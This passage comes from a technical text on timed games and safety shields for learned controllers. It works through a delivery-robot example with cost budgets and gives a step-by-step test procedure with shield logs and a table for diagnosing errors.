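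In a small example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the controller's second answer must be above 1 and below 2, which no whole number is. This explanation is a fixed list of moves that works whatever the controller does. Other explanations depend on the controller's answers and are harder to find and read.

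Their more realistic example is a drone that must avoid obstacles in wind. In one explanation, the wind is so strong that the drone cannot avoid a collision. In another, the drone recovers from the first gust, but a stronger one from the opposite direction pushes it into an obstacle. The second explanation shows that the specification lets the wind reverse from one step to the next, which the designer may consider unrealistic and exclude.

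They tested the search on eight specifications based on industrial problems, with two versions of each. Searching for fixed lists of up to 100 moves took 8 to 14 seconds with the faster of two methods, plus a few seconds of preparation. Searching for explanations that depend on the controller's responses took 6 to 89 minutes for up to 10 moves, and only half of the searches finished for up to 20 moves.

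In a weighted timed game, Max's best strategy can serve the same purpose. With a budget of 14, the delivery robot has no shield. Max picks lane A if the robot commits before 4/3 and lane B if it commits later, which works only if the traffic system chooses after the robot has committed. If the real traffic system announces the lane in advance, the model gives Max too much power. The robot can then commit at 2 for lane A, at a cost of 11, or at once for lane B, at a cost of 9. The value falls to 11, which is within the budget.

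This correction is safe only if the announcement is binding. If the traffic system announces lane A but changes the lane after the robot has committed at 2, the delivery costs 17. If the designer is unsure whether the announcement is binding, they should leave the move in the model, which at worst makes the shield too strict, and look for another way to lower the value.

### A test procedure

Tests should begin in simulation, where failures do no harm and the tester can make the environment as hostile as the model allows.

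1. *Check the solution.* Run the fallback strategy against Max's best strategy from many starting points, in a simulator built from the model. The total must match the stored value to within ε. For the robot starting at x = 0, it must be 14⅓ in both lanes. Any larger difference is a bug in the solver or the shield.
2. *Use bad agents.* The guarantee covers every agent, so the shield should also face one that acts at random and one that always proposes the most expensive move. A well-trained agent may never trigger the shield, as happened in some of Haroon and colleagues' tests, and then its runs provide no evidence that the shield works.
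3. *Use a hostile environment.* For the platoon, this means a leader that drives at full speed and then brakes as hard as it can.
4. *Break the model on purpose.* Raise a rate by 20%, open the door late, or report the wrong lane. This reveals which errors the log can detect and how large they can get before a run exceeds its budget.
5. *Run the real machine with the agent it will use.* Begin with a budget low enough that exceeding it does no damage.

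At every decision, the shield should log the location, the clock reading, the agent's proposal, what the shield did with it, and both the predicted and the measured cost and slack. The prediction uses the model's rates and weights from the start of the run, and the measurement uses the meter. The next table shows the log of a delivery with a budget of 16, where lane A's actual rate is 12 but the model's rate is 10.

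| Clock | Event | Predicted cost so far | Measured cost so far | Predicted slack | Measured slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Robot commits | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Traffic system picks lane A | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Door opens | 12.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Robot goes through the door | 13.5 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The delivery stayed within its budget, but the tester can find the error in the log. Waiting for the door was the robot's best move and should have left the slack unchanged, but the slack fell by 1. A fall in slack during one of the environment's moves may also indicate an error. The tester should ignore only differences smaller than the meter's known error.

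| Result | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost above the budget | Wrong model or too small a margin | First entry where measurement and prediction differ |
| Event that the model does not contain | Missing environment move | Whether the event can recur, and how late or how often |
| Shield intervenes in nearly every run | Tight budget or poor agent | Width of the permitted windows |
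| Run does not end | Missing progress rule | Agent's moves that cost nothing |

After an overrun, the tester should also check the log of action times. If every action was within the assumed jitter and the costs match, the tester should check the shield's software next.

The guarantee still holds when the shield intervenes often, but the agent then contributes little. With a budget of 14⅓, the budget causes the interventions, because hardly any agent could hit the robot's single permitted moment. With a budget of 17, an agent that still needs correction in most runs either has learned the task badly or can choose only times outside the window. Repeating the simulations with several budgets helps to show whether the budget or the agent causes the interventions.

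If there are no overruns in n runs, the overrun rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 runs and 0.03% for 10,000. This bound applies only to conditions like those of the test, so the tester has to start counting again after a change to the door or the traffic system. The tester also has to start again with a newly trained agent, because it can bring the system into states that earlier runs never reached.

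A run that never ends produces no total to compare with the budget, so the test needs its own time limit. When a run reaches that limit, the tester should look at the last entries in the log. If the agent keeps switching between charging modes without adding to the total, the shield lacks a limit on such moves or on waiting. If the robot is standing in front of a closed door, the model leaves out the possibility that the door stays shut.
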